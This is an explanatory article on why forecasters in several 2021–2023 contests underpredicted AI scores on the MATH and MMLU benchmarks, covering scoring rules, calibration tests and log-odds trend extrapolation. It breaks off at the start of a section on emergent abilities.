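# Why forecasters underpredicted AI benchmark progress in 2021–2023

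## The benchmarks, the contests and how a forecast is scored

In 2021 a group of professional forecasters predicted how well artificial intelligence would do on MATH, a set of high-school mathematics competition problems. They expected the best system to answer 12.7% of the problems correctly by June 30, 2022, but the best score on that date was 50.3%. Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley computer scientist who had commissioned the forecasts, placed this result in the far right tail of the forecasters' distribution, meaning that they had thought a score that high very unlikely (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023).

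MATH is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions on which researchers score AI models, usually by the percentage answered correctly. Because everyone uses the same questions, a benchmark gives forecasters a number they can predict and then check on a given date. Between 2019 and 2023, several organisations ran contests to forecast such scores, and the forecasts for the most closely watched tests of language models were mostly too low. Steinhardt's forecasters expected a score of 63.4% by June 2023 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which introduced the language model Chinchilla, reported a score of 67.6% in March 2022, fifteen months earlier.

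### The two tests

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) collects 12,500 problems from American contests such as the AMC and the AIME, 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. In one, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can choose. He can choose two yellows or any of six pairs of different colours, so the answer is 7.

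Only that final 7 is scored, so a good method with a mistake at the end gets no credit. A program compares the answer with the correct one, treating 0.5 and 1/2 as equal and ignoring units. The questions aren't multiple choice, so guessing scores almost nothing.

The models of the day did little better than that, scoring between 3.0% and 6.9%. The top score came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with extra training on mathematics exercises. GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but no such training, got 5.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend in scores as models grew and found that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. They concluded that real progress would require new algorithms.

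Six university students each attempted twenty of the problems. They had an hour and had to calculate by hand. A student who did not like mathematics got 8 right (40%). A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right (90%) and made arithmetic errors on the other two. The comparison is rough, because only six people took part and each problem was worth five percentage points, but 50.3% is above the lowest of the six scores.

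MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests knowledge of 57 subjects, including law, medicine, history and physics. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues had students collect its 15,908 questions from practice exams and other free online sources (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). One high-school mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26 and so on up to 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, but subtracting 25 from 100 gives 75. A professional medicine question describes a patient with low blood calcium after thyroid surgery and asks which of four vessels the surgeon damaged.

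MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25%, and a score of 30% is nearly as poor as 5% on MATH. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored at about chance, while the largest scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA, a smaller model with further training on other question-answering data, scored 48.9%. Untrained online workers scored 34.5%. The paper's estimate for experts is 89.8%, based on 95th-percentile scores on the original exams and an educated guess where no such scores existed.

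In mid-2021, the best published scores available to forecasters were 6.9% on MATH and 48.9% on MMLU. Models have since left little room for improvement on either test. The top MATH score was 94.8% when Metaculus, a public forecasting site, settled its question about the benchmark in January 2025. On MMLU, GPT-4's score of 86.4%, which Steinhardt recorded for June 2023, was already within four points of the estimated expert score.

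### How to read a forecast, and how to score one

In a contest of this kind, each forecaster spreads 100% of probability over the possible scores, putting more on those that seem more likely. The median is the score that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to be above or below. The 25th percentile is the score they give the result a 25% chance of falling below, and a 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

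For example, on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the crowd's forecast for one date had a 25th percentile of 70.7%, a median of 76.3% and a 75th percentile of 79.5%. The result was 69.6%. The crowd had given a score that low a little under one chance in four, so this was an ordinary miss, and the forecast was too optimistic. The June 2022 result of 50.3% was a much worse miss. It was above the top of the forecasters' 90% interval, so they had given a score that high less than one chance in twenty.

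A single miss does not show that a forecaster is bad, because unlikely things do happen. Over many questions, forecasters can be judged on calibration, the match between their stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If they are well calibrated, about one result in ten falls below their 10th percentile, another one in ten falls between the 10th and the 20th, and so on up the scale. If the results bunch near the top, the forecasts were systematically low. Prieto (2023) applied this test in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, after reversing the questions on which a lower number meant faster progress.

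To pay or rank people, organisers also need a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and a result into points. A rule is proper if forecasters can expect the most points by reporting what they believe. One proper rule, the logarithmic score, awards the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. These scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

Suppose the question is whether the best score on some test will pass 40% by next June, and a forecaster privately puts the chance at *p* = 10%. If she reports a probability *q*, the score she can expect is

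*p* ln(*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

The slope of this expression, *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), is zero only where *q* = *p*, so she gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Reporting her true belief of 10% gives an expected score of −0.33, compared with −0.47 for a more confident 1% and −0.44 for a more cautious 30%.

If the test result stays below 40%, a forecast that gave a 1% chance of passing 40% scores −0.01, and one that gave a 10% chance scores −0.11, so the overconfident forecast does better by about 0.1. If the result passes 40%, the scores are −4.6 and −2.3. One such surprise cancels the advantage the overconfident forecast gains over about two dozen questions without one. A forecaster who expects some surprises but doesn't know where they will occur should therefore widen her intervals.

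When the answer can fall anywhere in a range, the rule uses the height of the forecast's probability curve at the actual result. Prieto reports scores relative to a flat curve, which treats every value in the range as equally likely. A forecast that does only as well as the flat curve scores zero, and a better one scores above zero.

### Four forecasting exercises

Steinhardt's contest ran on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate predictions. His group commissioned six questions, two on geopolitics and four on AI capabilities, and presented the forecasts on his blog, Bounded Regret, in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (August 18, 2021). The capability questions covered MATH, MMLU, a video-recognition test, and a test of recognizing images deliberately altered to fool the model. For each test, forecasters predicted the best score as of June 30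 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for all four years, which averaged about $20 per person for each yearly question among the 60 to 70 participants. Forecasters could revise their answers after the first results, and forecasts for June 2023 stayed open until August 14, 2022, six weeks after the 50.3% result on MATH. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide some forecast distributions could be.

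Metaculus also ran questions on MATH and MMLU. Anyone can forecast there, and the site combines the entries into a community forecast. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) opened on December 13, 2021, drew 76 forecasters and ran until January 1, 2025. Other Metaculus questions covered scores on both tests on a series of dates, including June 30, 2023, which Hypermind also used, so the two crowds can be compared directly. Steinhardt published his own forecasts and reasoning on July 17, 2022.

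The June 2023 questions resolved to the highest accuracy that anyone had credibly claimed for a machine-learning system by that date, with some restrictions. Systems could not train on the test questions. On MATH they also could not use a calculator, a condition that dates from a Metaculus clarification in early 2022. In the comments under Steinhardt's review, someone who had helped collect the human scores explained the ban. With a powerful calculator, a solver can try a thousand candidate answers on many AIME problems, so the test would measure the ability to write a short script. The students in the original paper had worked without calculators, as AMC and AIME contestants do. The commenter saw no harm in calculators on MMLU, since many of the exams it draws on allow them.

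These restrictions lowered the recorded results considerably. The official MATH result for June 2023 was 69.6%. Shortly afterwards, GPT-4 with a tool for running code reached 84.3%, but that result did not count. Steinhardt also excluded a method that had added about ten points, because its developers had trained it on data that the rules did not allow. The strict rules therefore made forecasts look less pessimistic than they were, so the rules cannot be the cause of the underprediction.

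The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) included two kinds of forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it, describes them in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* as specialists in fields relevant to threats to humanity, and superforecasters with a record of accuracy over short horizons. The word superforecaster comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to answer questions for IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. The project gave the name to the top 2% of its volunteers each year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

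The XPT had 169 participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, one of the institute's forum posts, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but accounts of the tournament disagree on the split, and only the total is certain. The experts came from several fields, so fewer of them knew AI well. That smaller group may also have been unusual, because a commenter on the announcement said that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

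The tournament ran from June to October 2022, in four stages. Participants made forecasts, read one another's reasoning, tried to persuade one another and forecast again. The institute paid bonuses to those who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted what the other participants would say. The typical first forecast dates from July and the typical final one from October, so the 50.3% on MATH appeared as participants were making their first forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the tournament had 172 questions, of which 38 have resolved. The XPT's questions on MATH and MMLU covered 2024 and 2030 but not 2023.

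The earliest and broadest of the four is the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, which the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $121,124 contract for Hypermind to collaborate on it. The tournament's 111 questions had horizons of six months to more than six years and carried prize money, and between 25 and 100 people answered each. The questions covered benchmarks, computing hardware, counts of research papers and economic indicators. This range lets an analyst check whether forecasters were too low about AI in general or only about test scores. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers, and Prieto compared those answers with the Metaculus forecast at the time each question closed.

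The four exercises drew partly on the same people. One commenter under Steinhardt's review had forecast both on Hypermind and in the XPT, but had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score months before the public did. This overlap makes the four similar errors weaker evidence than they would be if the groups had been separate.

### Five proposed explanations

Some of the error may lie in the contests themselves, or in bad luck. Five other explanations place it in the making of the forecast:

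- Forecasters extended a straight line through percentage scores, although progress on a test tends to follow an S-shaped curve that is straight only on another scale, the log-odds.
- They started from the best score anyone had reported, when methods already in print would have produced a higher one if someone had put them together.
- They left too little room for new techniques, such as having a model write out its working, taking the most common of many answers, or training it further on mathematics.
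- They expected too little growth in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that developers spend on training a model.
- They pictured steady progress towards a date, while actual scores jump whenever a laboratory happens to release a model.

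## How large the misses were, and whether the contests caused them

Hypermind's forecasters underpredicted the best score on MATH by almost 38 percentage points in June 2022 and by about 49 points in June 2023. In August 2021 they expected the best score to be 21% in June 2023, 31% in June 2024 and 52% in June 2025. It passed 50% in June 2022, three years earlier than they forecast, and was 69.6% a year later.

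MATH was the extreme case. The table below compares the median forecasts on all four Hypermind benchmarks with the results, and adds the final Metaculus forecast for MATH in June 2023. A plus sign in the last column means the score was above the forecast. Something Something v2 tests video recognition, and adversarial CIFAR-10 uses images altered to fool the model.

| Who forecast, and when | Benchmark and date | Median forecast (%) | Result (%) | Difference (points) |
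|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, August 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7 | 50.3 | +37.6 |
| Hypermind, August 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1 | 67.5 | +10.4 |
| Hypermind, August 2021 | Something Something v2, June 2022 | 73.0 | 75.3 | +2.3 |
| Hypermind, August 2021 | Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | 70.4 | 66.6 | −3.8 |
| Hypermind, August 2021 | MATH, June 2023 | 21 | 69.6 | +49 |
| Hypermind, August 2021 | MMLU, June 2023 | 63.4 | 86.4 | +23.0 |
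| Hypermind, August 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 64.1 | 69.6 | +5.5 |
| Hypermind, August 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5 | 86.4 | +13.9 |
| Metaculus, at the close | MATH, June 2023 | 76.3 | 69.6 | −6.7 |

In the June 2022 round, the results on MATH and MMLU were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. The other two results fell within the intervals, though the forecasters had overestimated performance on the altered images. Steinhardt found this contrast somewhat worrying because it suggested that models were quickly becoming more capable but were slow to become more robust.

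Most of the error on MATH disappeared once forecasters had seen the 50.3% result. By August 2022 they had raised their median for June 2023 from 21% to 64.1%, which left them 5.5 points short. They still did not expect much faster progress on MMLU, where they raised their median only from 63.4% to 72.5%, and the 86.4% result fell far outside the range they thought likely. From June 2022, they expected scores to rise in a year by about 14 points on MATH and 5 on MMLU, and both rose by 19.

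### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared the XPT's forecasts with actual outcomes for three language benchmarks and one mathematical milestone. One of the benchmarks, QuALITY, is a reading test with multiple-choice questions about long passages. The milestone, which AI systems reached in July 2025, is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the strongest school-age mathematicians. The table gives the probability each group assigned to each outcome.

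| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The institute's summary does not define the outcomes further. The figures presumably give the chance of a score at least as high as the one achieved, since the probability of one exact score would be close to zero. The experts' forecast for MATH in 2024 fits that reading, because a score with a 21.4% chance of being reached would lie between their median of 80% and their 95th percentile of 95%. For the Olympiad, participants forecast the year of the first gold medal, and the figure is presumably their probability of a gold by 2025.

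If that reading is right, a well-calibrated group would assign the actual results a probability of about 50% on average, because results would fall above and below its medians equally often. The experts' misses on the three benchmarks were ordinary. They gave the MMLU result a 25% chance and the QuALITY result slightly under 50%. The superforecasters gave the MATH and MMLU results less than a 10% chance each.

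### How far the word "systematic" goes

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes from Steinhardt's contest that AI experts and superforecasters alike "systematically underestimated progress" on benchmarks such as MATH, with results in the far right tail of their distributions. The first Hypermind results did fall in the far right tail, but professional forecasters made those predictions. Nobody collected forecasts from AI experts that year, and Steinhardt had only an impression of their views from conversations. When experts did record forecasts in the XPT, they came closer to the actual results than the superforecasters did.

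The retelling in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a similar problem. It describes a contest on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, and leaves out the one test on which the crowd had been too optimistic. It also counts Steinhardt's own MATH forecast for 2023 among the underestimates, although the result fell at his 41st percentile, so he had expected slightly more progress than occurred.

The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament offers a better test because its questions covered a wider range. Prieto found no overall bias across the 69 that had resolved. When he split them by subject, he found that forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing hardware and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts for economic indicators were also slightly too high, but chance could easily explain the difference.

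Some of those overpredictions are weak evidence about AI. One hardware measure was the total computing power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the top machines have no graphics chips. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Prieto raised both objections, and he noted that nobody else had thoroughly checked his results. Still, the tournament does not support the idea that forecasters underpredicted everything to do with AI. An earlier analysis, from July 2021, of 64 resolved Metaculus questions on AI found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters tended to expect progress too soon.

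Metaculus's median forecast for MATH in June 2023 was also 6.7 points too high. According to Metaculus, the question opened on July 4, 2022, four days after the 50.3% score came out, so everybody who answered it could have known about the jump. The direction of this miss depends on the rule about training data, because the method that Steinhardt excluded would have put the result near 80%, above the median.

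The XPT's participants were much too optimistic about climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. It is therefore hard to blame the participants' low forecasts of AI scores on a general caution about technology.

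The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Part of their advantage on the AI benchmarks may come from specialists' tendency to expect a lot from their own field, and high expectations happened to be right for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the two groups performed equally well across all 38 resolved questions.

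A critic called Metaculus's yes-or-no forecasts on AI little better than chance, citing a Brier score of 0.207. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Metaculus examined its record and replied that 0.207 is better than chance, that the critic had used a small subset of its questions, and that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines overall. But forecasters can beat a baseline and still make errors that don't cancel out, as they did on benchmarks.

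### Were the contests at fault?

If the Hypermind forecasters were careless, or if the website distorted their forecasts, the misses would be weak evidence of how hard AI is to forecast. Steinhardt considered this possibility in July 2022 and listed several weaknesses in his contest.

The prizes were small, and nobody has much reason to spend an afternoon on a question that pays about $20. But Steinhardt had also paid roughly $2,500 for a single forecast of the best MATH score in 2026 from Samotsvety, a forecasting group he chose for its track record and its particular interest in AI. The 50.3% result was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Samotsvety therefore gave only about a one in four chance that the best score in 2026 would be above 50.3%, and a model reached that score in 2022. Samotsvety made no forecast for 2022, but the same result would presumably have been at an even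 higher percentile.

Prize money did not visibly help Metaculus either. Its AI Progress Tournament paid for accuracy, but Prieto found an average logarithmic score of 0.701 when the tournament's questions closed, worse than the 2.17 for all the site's questions with numerical answers. The AI questions may have been harder, so this doesn't show that prizes are useless. But if low pay had been the main cause of the misses, the paid tournament should have scored better.

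Hypermind's cap on the width of a forecast is a more serious complaint. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good general record, entered the contest and posted his predictions on his blog. His MATH forecast missed by even more than the crowd's. He later commented that he had not reached the cap on that question, though he would probably have put more weight on high scores if Hypermind had let him combine several curves, as Metaculus does. Even then, he thought it 90% likely that the result, 50.3%, would have been above his 95th percentile.

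The cap did limit Lifland's MMLU forecast. His notes from the time ask "Why is the max SD so low???", where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of a forecast's width. He put a 40% chance on a looser cap bringing the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, and perhaps inside the crowd's. So the interface may explain one of the two results outside the intervals, but not the other, MATH. Samotsvety used a different tool, Elicit, which set no limit on the shape of a forecast.

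Someone who had competed on Hypermind wondered whether its 2023 figures included forecasts from the year before that nobody had updated. There is no public answer, but the medians moved by 43 points on MATH and 9 on MMLU between the two summers, so many participants must have revised. Participants also had a warning on July 17, 2022, four weeks before the questions closed, when Steinhardt wrote publicly that a median of 72.5% on MMLU seemed too low. Stale forecasts can't explain the June 2022 miss on MATH, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question resolved, too late for anyone to revise in response.

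Old information hurt the superforecasters in the XPT's first stage. Their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above a score that a model had already achieved. Steinhardt suspected that some of them had run out of time, and that the experts did better partly because they had heard about that score. But the superforecasters then had about three months to catch up, and they still gave the eventual result a probability of only 9.3%. Prieto's data also give little reason to blame the age of forecasts, since he found no difference in accuracy between questions that closed shortly before their resolution date and questions that closed long before it.

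The remaining possible cause is the choice of forecasters. Most of Hypermind's professionals were used to questions about geopolitics, and the participant who asked about stale forecasts thought them less informed about AI than other crowds. The 2023 ranking is consistent with his view, since Metaculus did better than Hypermind on MMLU. The choice of forecasters matters in Prieto's figures too. An earlier Metaculus series, answered by a mix of the site's best forecasters and AI safety experts, had an average logarithmic score of 1.766 on its 11 resolved numerical questions, more than twice the later tournament's average.

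A lack of general forecasting skill does not explain the misses well, though. In the XPT, a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, while the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18. The superforecasters did well in the tournament as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual participants did no better than a rule that assumed no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Expecting little change was reasonable on those questions, but AI scores were changing quickly.

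### What AI researchers expected

Steinhardt, whose group created MATH, also underestimated progress on it in 2021. He called the crowd's prediction of more than 50% by 2025 "a big update". He wrote that a system that solved more than half the problems would impress him, and that one that solved 80% would impress him even more. The crowd's forecasts pointed to 80% by about 2028, which he said "still just seems wild to me". The best score was 94.8% at the start of 2025.

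He believed the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than he had, because he considered himself somewhat more optimistic about progress than his colleagues. Some of his students thought he was much more optimistic. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was too far beyond what models could do. This evidence is thin, because nobody wrote down a number and people tend to remember remarks that later turned out wrong.

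AI Impacts formally surveyed machine-learning experts in mid-2022. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, they thought it would take years for AI to write a high-school history essay or to answer easily googled questions better than an expert. ChatGPT came out a few months later. This is consistent with Steinhardt's anecdotes, but it is debatable whether ChatGPT met those milestones as the experts understood them, whereas a score of 50.3% is not open to that dispute.

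By August 2023 Steinhardt had changed his mind about experts. Those in the XPT had done better than the superforecasters, and he saw two likely reasons. Experts who volunteer for a forecasting contest may be better at forecasting than their colleagues, and people think harder when they must write down a probability for a small reward than when they are talking casually. The second reason is the best argument that effort matters. It also means researchers' informal pessimism in 2021 may be a poor guide to what they would have predicted if paid to work it out.

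### A median that is too low and an interval that is too narrow

A result can fall outside a forecaster's 90% interval because the interval was centred in the wrong place, because it was too narrow, or both. The two errors need different remedies, and simple arithmetic helps to tell them apart.

If a forecast follows a bell curve, its 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median. The June 2022 MMLU result was 10.4 points above the median, so a standard deviation of 10.4/1.645, or 6.3 points, would have put it at the upper end of a 90% interval running from about 47% to 67.5%. That interval would have been sensible, since the best score when the forecast was made was 48.9%, so a wider forecast with the same median could have included the result.

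The same repair fails on MATH. The result was 37.6 points above the median, so the standard deviation would have to be 23 points and the interval would start at −25%, an impossible score. The repair also fails on MMLU for June 2023, where the interval would have to run from 58.6% to 86.4%. The record was already 67.5%, and because a record can't fall, the lower part of that interval is impossible. In both cases the forecaster needs a higher median or a lopsided curve with a long upper tail.

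A commenter under Steinhardt's 2022 review argued that forecasters should have given high MATH scores more probability. In mid-2021 researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, and all of them had scored badly, so nobody knew much about how fast scores could rise. On another benchmark, LAMBADA, in which a model must predict the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. The commenter thought that even a score of 80% on MATH should have been given more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards. On this view, the median forecast of 12.7% was defensible.

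A single question isn't enough to tell whether forecasters' medians were too low or their ranges too narrow, but many questions can be. If the medians are right and the ranges are too narrow, results will fall outside the ranges on both sides. Prieto found something like this in the Metaculus tournament as a whole. When a forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th, whereas with calibrated forecasts it would fall between them four times out of five. Overconfidence was thus common across the tournament and also led to bad misses where results fell short of forecasts, while the low medians were specific to benchmarks.

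Comparing the XPT's experts with Steinhardt shows the effect of a forecast's width, because their medians for MATH in 2024 were almost the same, at 80% and 80.7%, but the experts' 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%. In August 2023 the Metaculus crowd, with a year's more information, gave a 15% chance of a result above the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance of one above his. If those percentiles had been in the right place, each chance would have been 5%.

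### Deciding whether a set of misses is a bias

Prieto's method suggests a procedure that works for any collection of forecasts.

1. Gather all the questions that the organisers fixed in advance, including the ones that people no longer talk about, and turn them so that a higher number always means faster progress.
2. Take each forecast from a set time before the result. A forecast from the last day may only repeat a known score. Barnett's Metaculus question on MATH stayed open until the day it resolved, and its final median of 95.05% was a quarter of a point from the result.
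3. Find the percentile of the forecast at which each result fell, and compare these percentiles with an even spread from 0 to 100.
4. Treat results that share a cause as one piece of evidence.
5. Repeat the comparison within categories chosen beforehand.

For the third step, Prieto used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It finds the percentile where the share of results below it differs most from the share a calibrated forecaster would see, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

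If the XPT figures give the chance of an outcome at least as good as the real one, the superforecasters' four results fell at the 80th, 91st, 93rd and 98th percentiles of their forecasts. With calibrated forecasts, 80% of results should fall below the 80th percentile, but none did, so the gap is 80 points. If the four questions are independent, a calibrated forecaster would see a gap that large about three times in a thousand. The experts' results fell at the 57th, 75th, 79th and 91st percentiles. Their largest gap is 57 points, which would happen by chance about one time in ten. These four questions are therefore good evidence of bias among the superforecasters but only weak evidence of it among the experts.

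The fourth step weakens both conclusions because the results were not independent. Language models improve on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together, and the same progress produced the Olympiad result. If all four results count as one event, the superforecasters had one surprise, which they had given about a 10% chance. The right probability is somewhere between that and 0.3%. Hypermind's results have the same problem. Three of the six in its two rounds fell above the 95th percentile, which would happen to a calibrated crowd about 0.2% of the time if the questions were independent. But two of the three were on MMLU, with overlapping forecasters and a shared trend.

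The fifth step compares benchmarks with other questions that the same crowd answered over the same period. Prieto compared the average percentiles of his four categories. The 95% range for benchmarks did not overlap with the range for hardware or for paper counts, and it overlapped with the range for economic indicators by two points. In a regression that estimated the differences between all the categories at once, every other category was below benchmarks, and chance would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time. A forecaster who corrects for past underprediction should therefore apply the correction to benchmark scores, and leave her forecasts of hardware and paper counts unchanged or lower them.

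## Choosing the scale: did forecasters draw straight lines through raw accuracy?

Percentage scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, while computing power and paper counts have no upper limit. That difference could explain why the same forecasters were too low on benchmarks but not on their other questions. Most tests contain a few easy questions, many of middling difficulty and a few very hard ones, so a steadily improving model's score will rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, in an S-shaped curve. A straight line extended from the flat bottom of the curve will predict too little progress, while one extended from the steep middle will predict too much and eventually pass 100%. The best MATH score in mid-2021 was 6.9%, near the bottom of the curve, so this explanation is at least consistent with forecasts that were too low.

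### How log-odds straighten the curve

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve,

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))),

where *p* is the score at time *t*, *m* is the date when the score reaches 50%, and *k* sets the speed. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *k*(*t* − *m*).

If a benchmark score follows a logistic curve over time, its log-odds follow a straight line. A score of 10% has log-odds of −2.2, 50% has 0 and 90% has 2.2. A forecaster who expects logistic progress can convert the past scores to log-odds, extend a straight line, and convert the result back to a percentage.

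The same increase in log-odds adds a different number of percentage points depending on the starting score. An increase of 0.5 adds 4 points to a score of 6.9%, 12 points to a score of 50% and fewer than 4 points to a score of 90%. Between about 30% and 70%, the relationship between accuracy and log-odds is nearly linear, so the choice of scale hardly matters there.

MMLU needs another adjustment, because a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *s* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. It scores *p* = *s* + 0.25(1 − *s*), and solving for *s* gives

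*s* = (*p* − 0.25)/0.75.

By this formula, GPT-3 knew 25.2% of the answers when it scored 43.9%, and GPT-4 knew 81.9% when it scored 86.4%. Without the correction, a blind guesser has log-odds of −1.1, which places it partway up the curve even though it knows none of the answers. MATH isn't multiple choice, so its scores can be converted to log-odds without this correction.

### The shape of the 2021 forecasts

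If Hypermind's forecasters had drawn a straight line through raw accuracy, their medians for MATH would have risen by the same number of points each year. The table starts from the best MATH score at the time of their forecasts.

| Date | Median forecast (%) | Gain (points) | Log-odds | Gain (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 (actual) | 6.9 | | −2.60 | |
| June 2022 | 12.7 | 5.8 | −1.93 | 0.67 |
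| June 2023 | 21 | 8.3 | −1.32 | 0.60 |
| June 2024 | 31 | 10 | −0.80 | 0.52 |
| June 2025 | 52 | 21 | +0.08 | 0.88 |

The gains in percentage points nearly quadruple, while the gains in log-odds stay between about 0.5 and 0.9. A straight line through the first two rows would reach 30% in 2025 if drawn in percentage points and 52% if drawn in log-odds. The forecasters predicted 52%. As a group, they behaved almost as if they were using log-odds, the right scale, though some may not have known of it.

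The forecasters underestimated the slope. The best MATH score rose by 2.61 in log-odds between August 2021 and June 2022, compared with the 0.67 they expected. That ten-month gain was about as large as the one they had expected over four years. The gain in the following year was 0.82, not far above their forecast of 0.60, but by then their starting level was much too low.

On MMLU, by contrast, the crowd expected progress to slow, with its median forecasts rising by 8.2 points and then by 6.3. After the correction for guessing, those gains are 0.47 and 0.34 in log-odds, while the actual gains were 1.03 and 1.24. Repeating the crowd's first log-odds gain would have given a forecast of 65.9% for June 2023 instead of 63.4%. The result was 86.4%, so extrapolating in log-odds would have removed only 2.5 points of the 23-point error.

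Log-odds could also have let a forecaster borrow a slope from a different test. In 2021 MATH had no history to extend, because all its scores had come out together. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, which was almost the same as on MATH. One benchmark, picked by a commenter after the event, proves little. Still, a forecaster who had collected first-year gains from a dozen tests would have had some reason to think 0.67 was low.

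### Extending the trend in 2022

By the summer of 2022 MATH did have a trend. The score had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, or 2.9 points a month. Steinhardt calculated in his July 2022 forecast that another year at that rate would bring it to 85.1%. Extending the trend in log-odds, at 0.174 a month, gives 89.1%. The actual score was 69.6%, so the supposedly better log-odds scale gave an error of 19.5 points instead of 15.5.

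GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in results published with the test in September 2020, and Chinchilla scored 67.5% eighteen months later. GPT-3 is the natural starting point because, like Chinchilla, it had no extra training on questions of this kind. The table extends the line between the two scores to June 2023, in percentage points and in log-odds corrected for guessing, and compares it with a forecast of no change.

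| Method | MATH, June 2023 (%) | MMLU, June 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No change from June 2022 | 50.3 | 67.5 |
| Straight line in points | 85.1 | 87.2 |
| Straight line in log-odds | 89.1 | 85.1 |
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1 | 72.5 |
| Result | 69.6 | 86.4 |

On MMLU, both lines came within 1.3 points of the result and easily beat the professional forecasters. This was partly luck, because it depended on dating the 67.5% score to March 2022. Dating it to June, when it was still the record, gives a forecast of about 81% on both scales. Steinhardt estimated a gain of 1.2 points a month from the leaderboard, which gives 81.9%. The choice of date changes the forecast by 5 or 6 points, compared with at most 2 for the choice of scale.

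The MATH forecast required a judgement about how much progress would slow down. Steinhardt looked at the history of other benchmarks, where progress was often fast at first and then slower, and guessed that MATH would improve 60% as fast as before. On the raw scale, that gives 71%, which is very close to the result. The same slowdown applied in log-odds gives 78%. He also expected progress on MMLU to slow to 75% of its earlier pace, but it did not slow.

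Simple rules like these have a good record. Individual participants in the XPT did no better than the no-change rule, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that they also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of a group's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. However, those comparisons cover all the resolved questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. On the two benchmarks in the table, the no-change rule was off by 19 points each time, while the trend rule was very accurate on one and far off on the other.

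### All-or-nothing scoring

The way answers are scored can also bend a curve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By that definition, nobody could predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from smaller models. If MATH performance were emergent in this sense, no choice of scale would help forecasters predict it.

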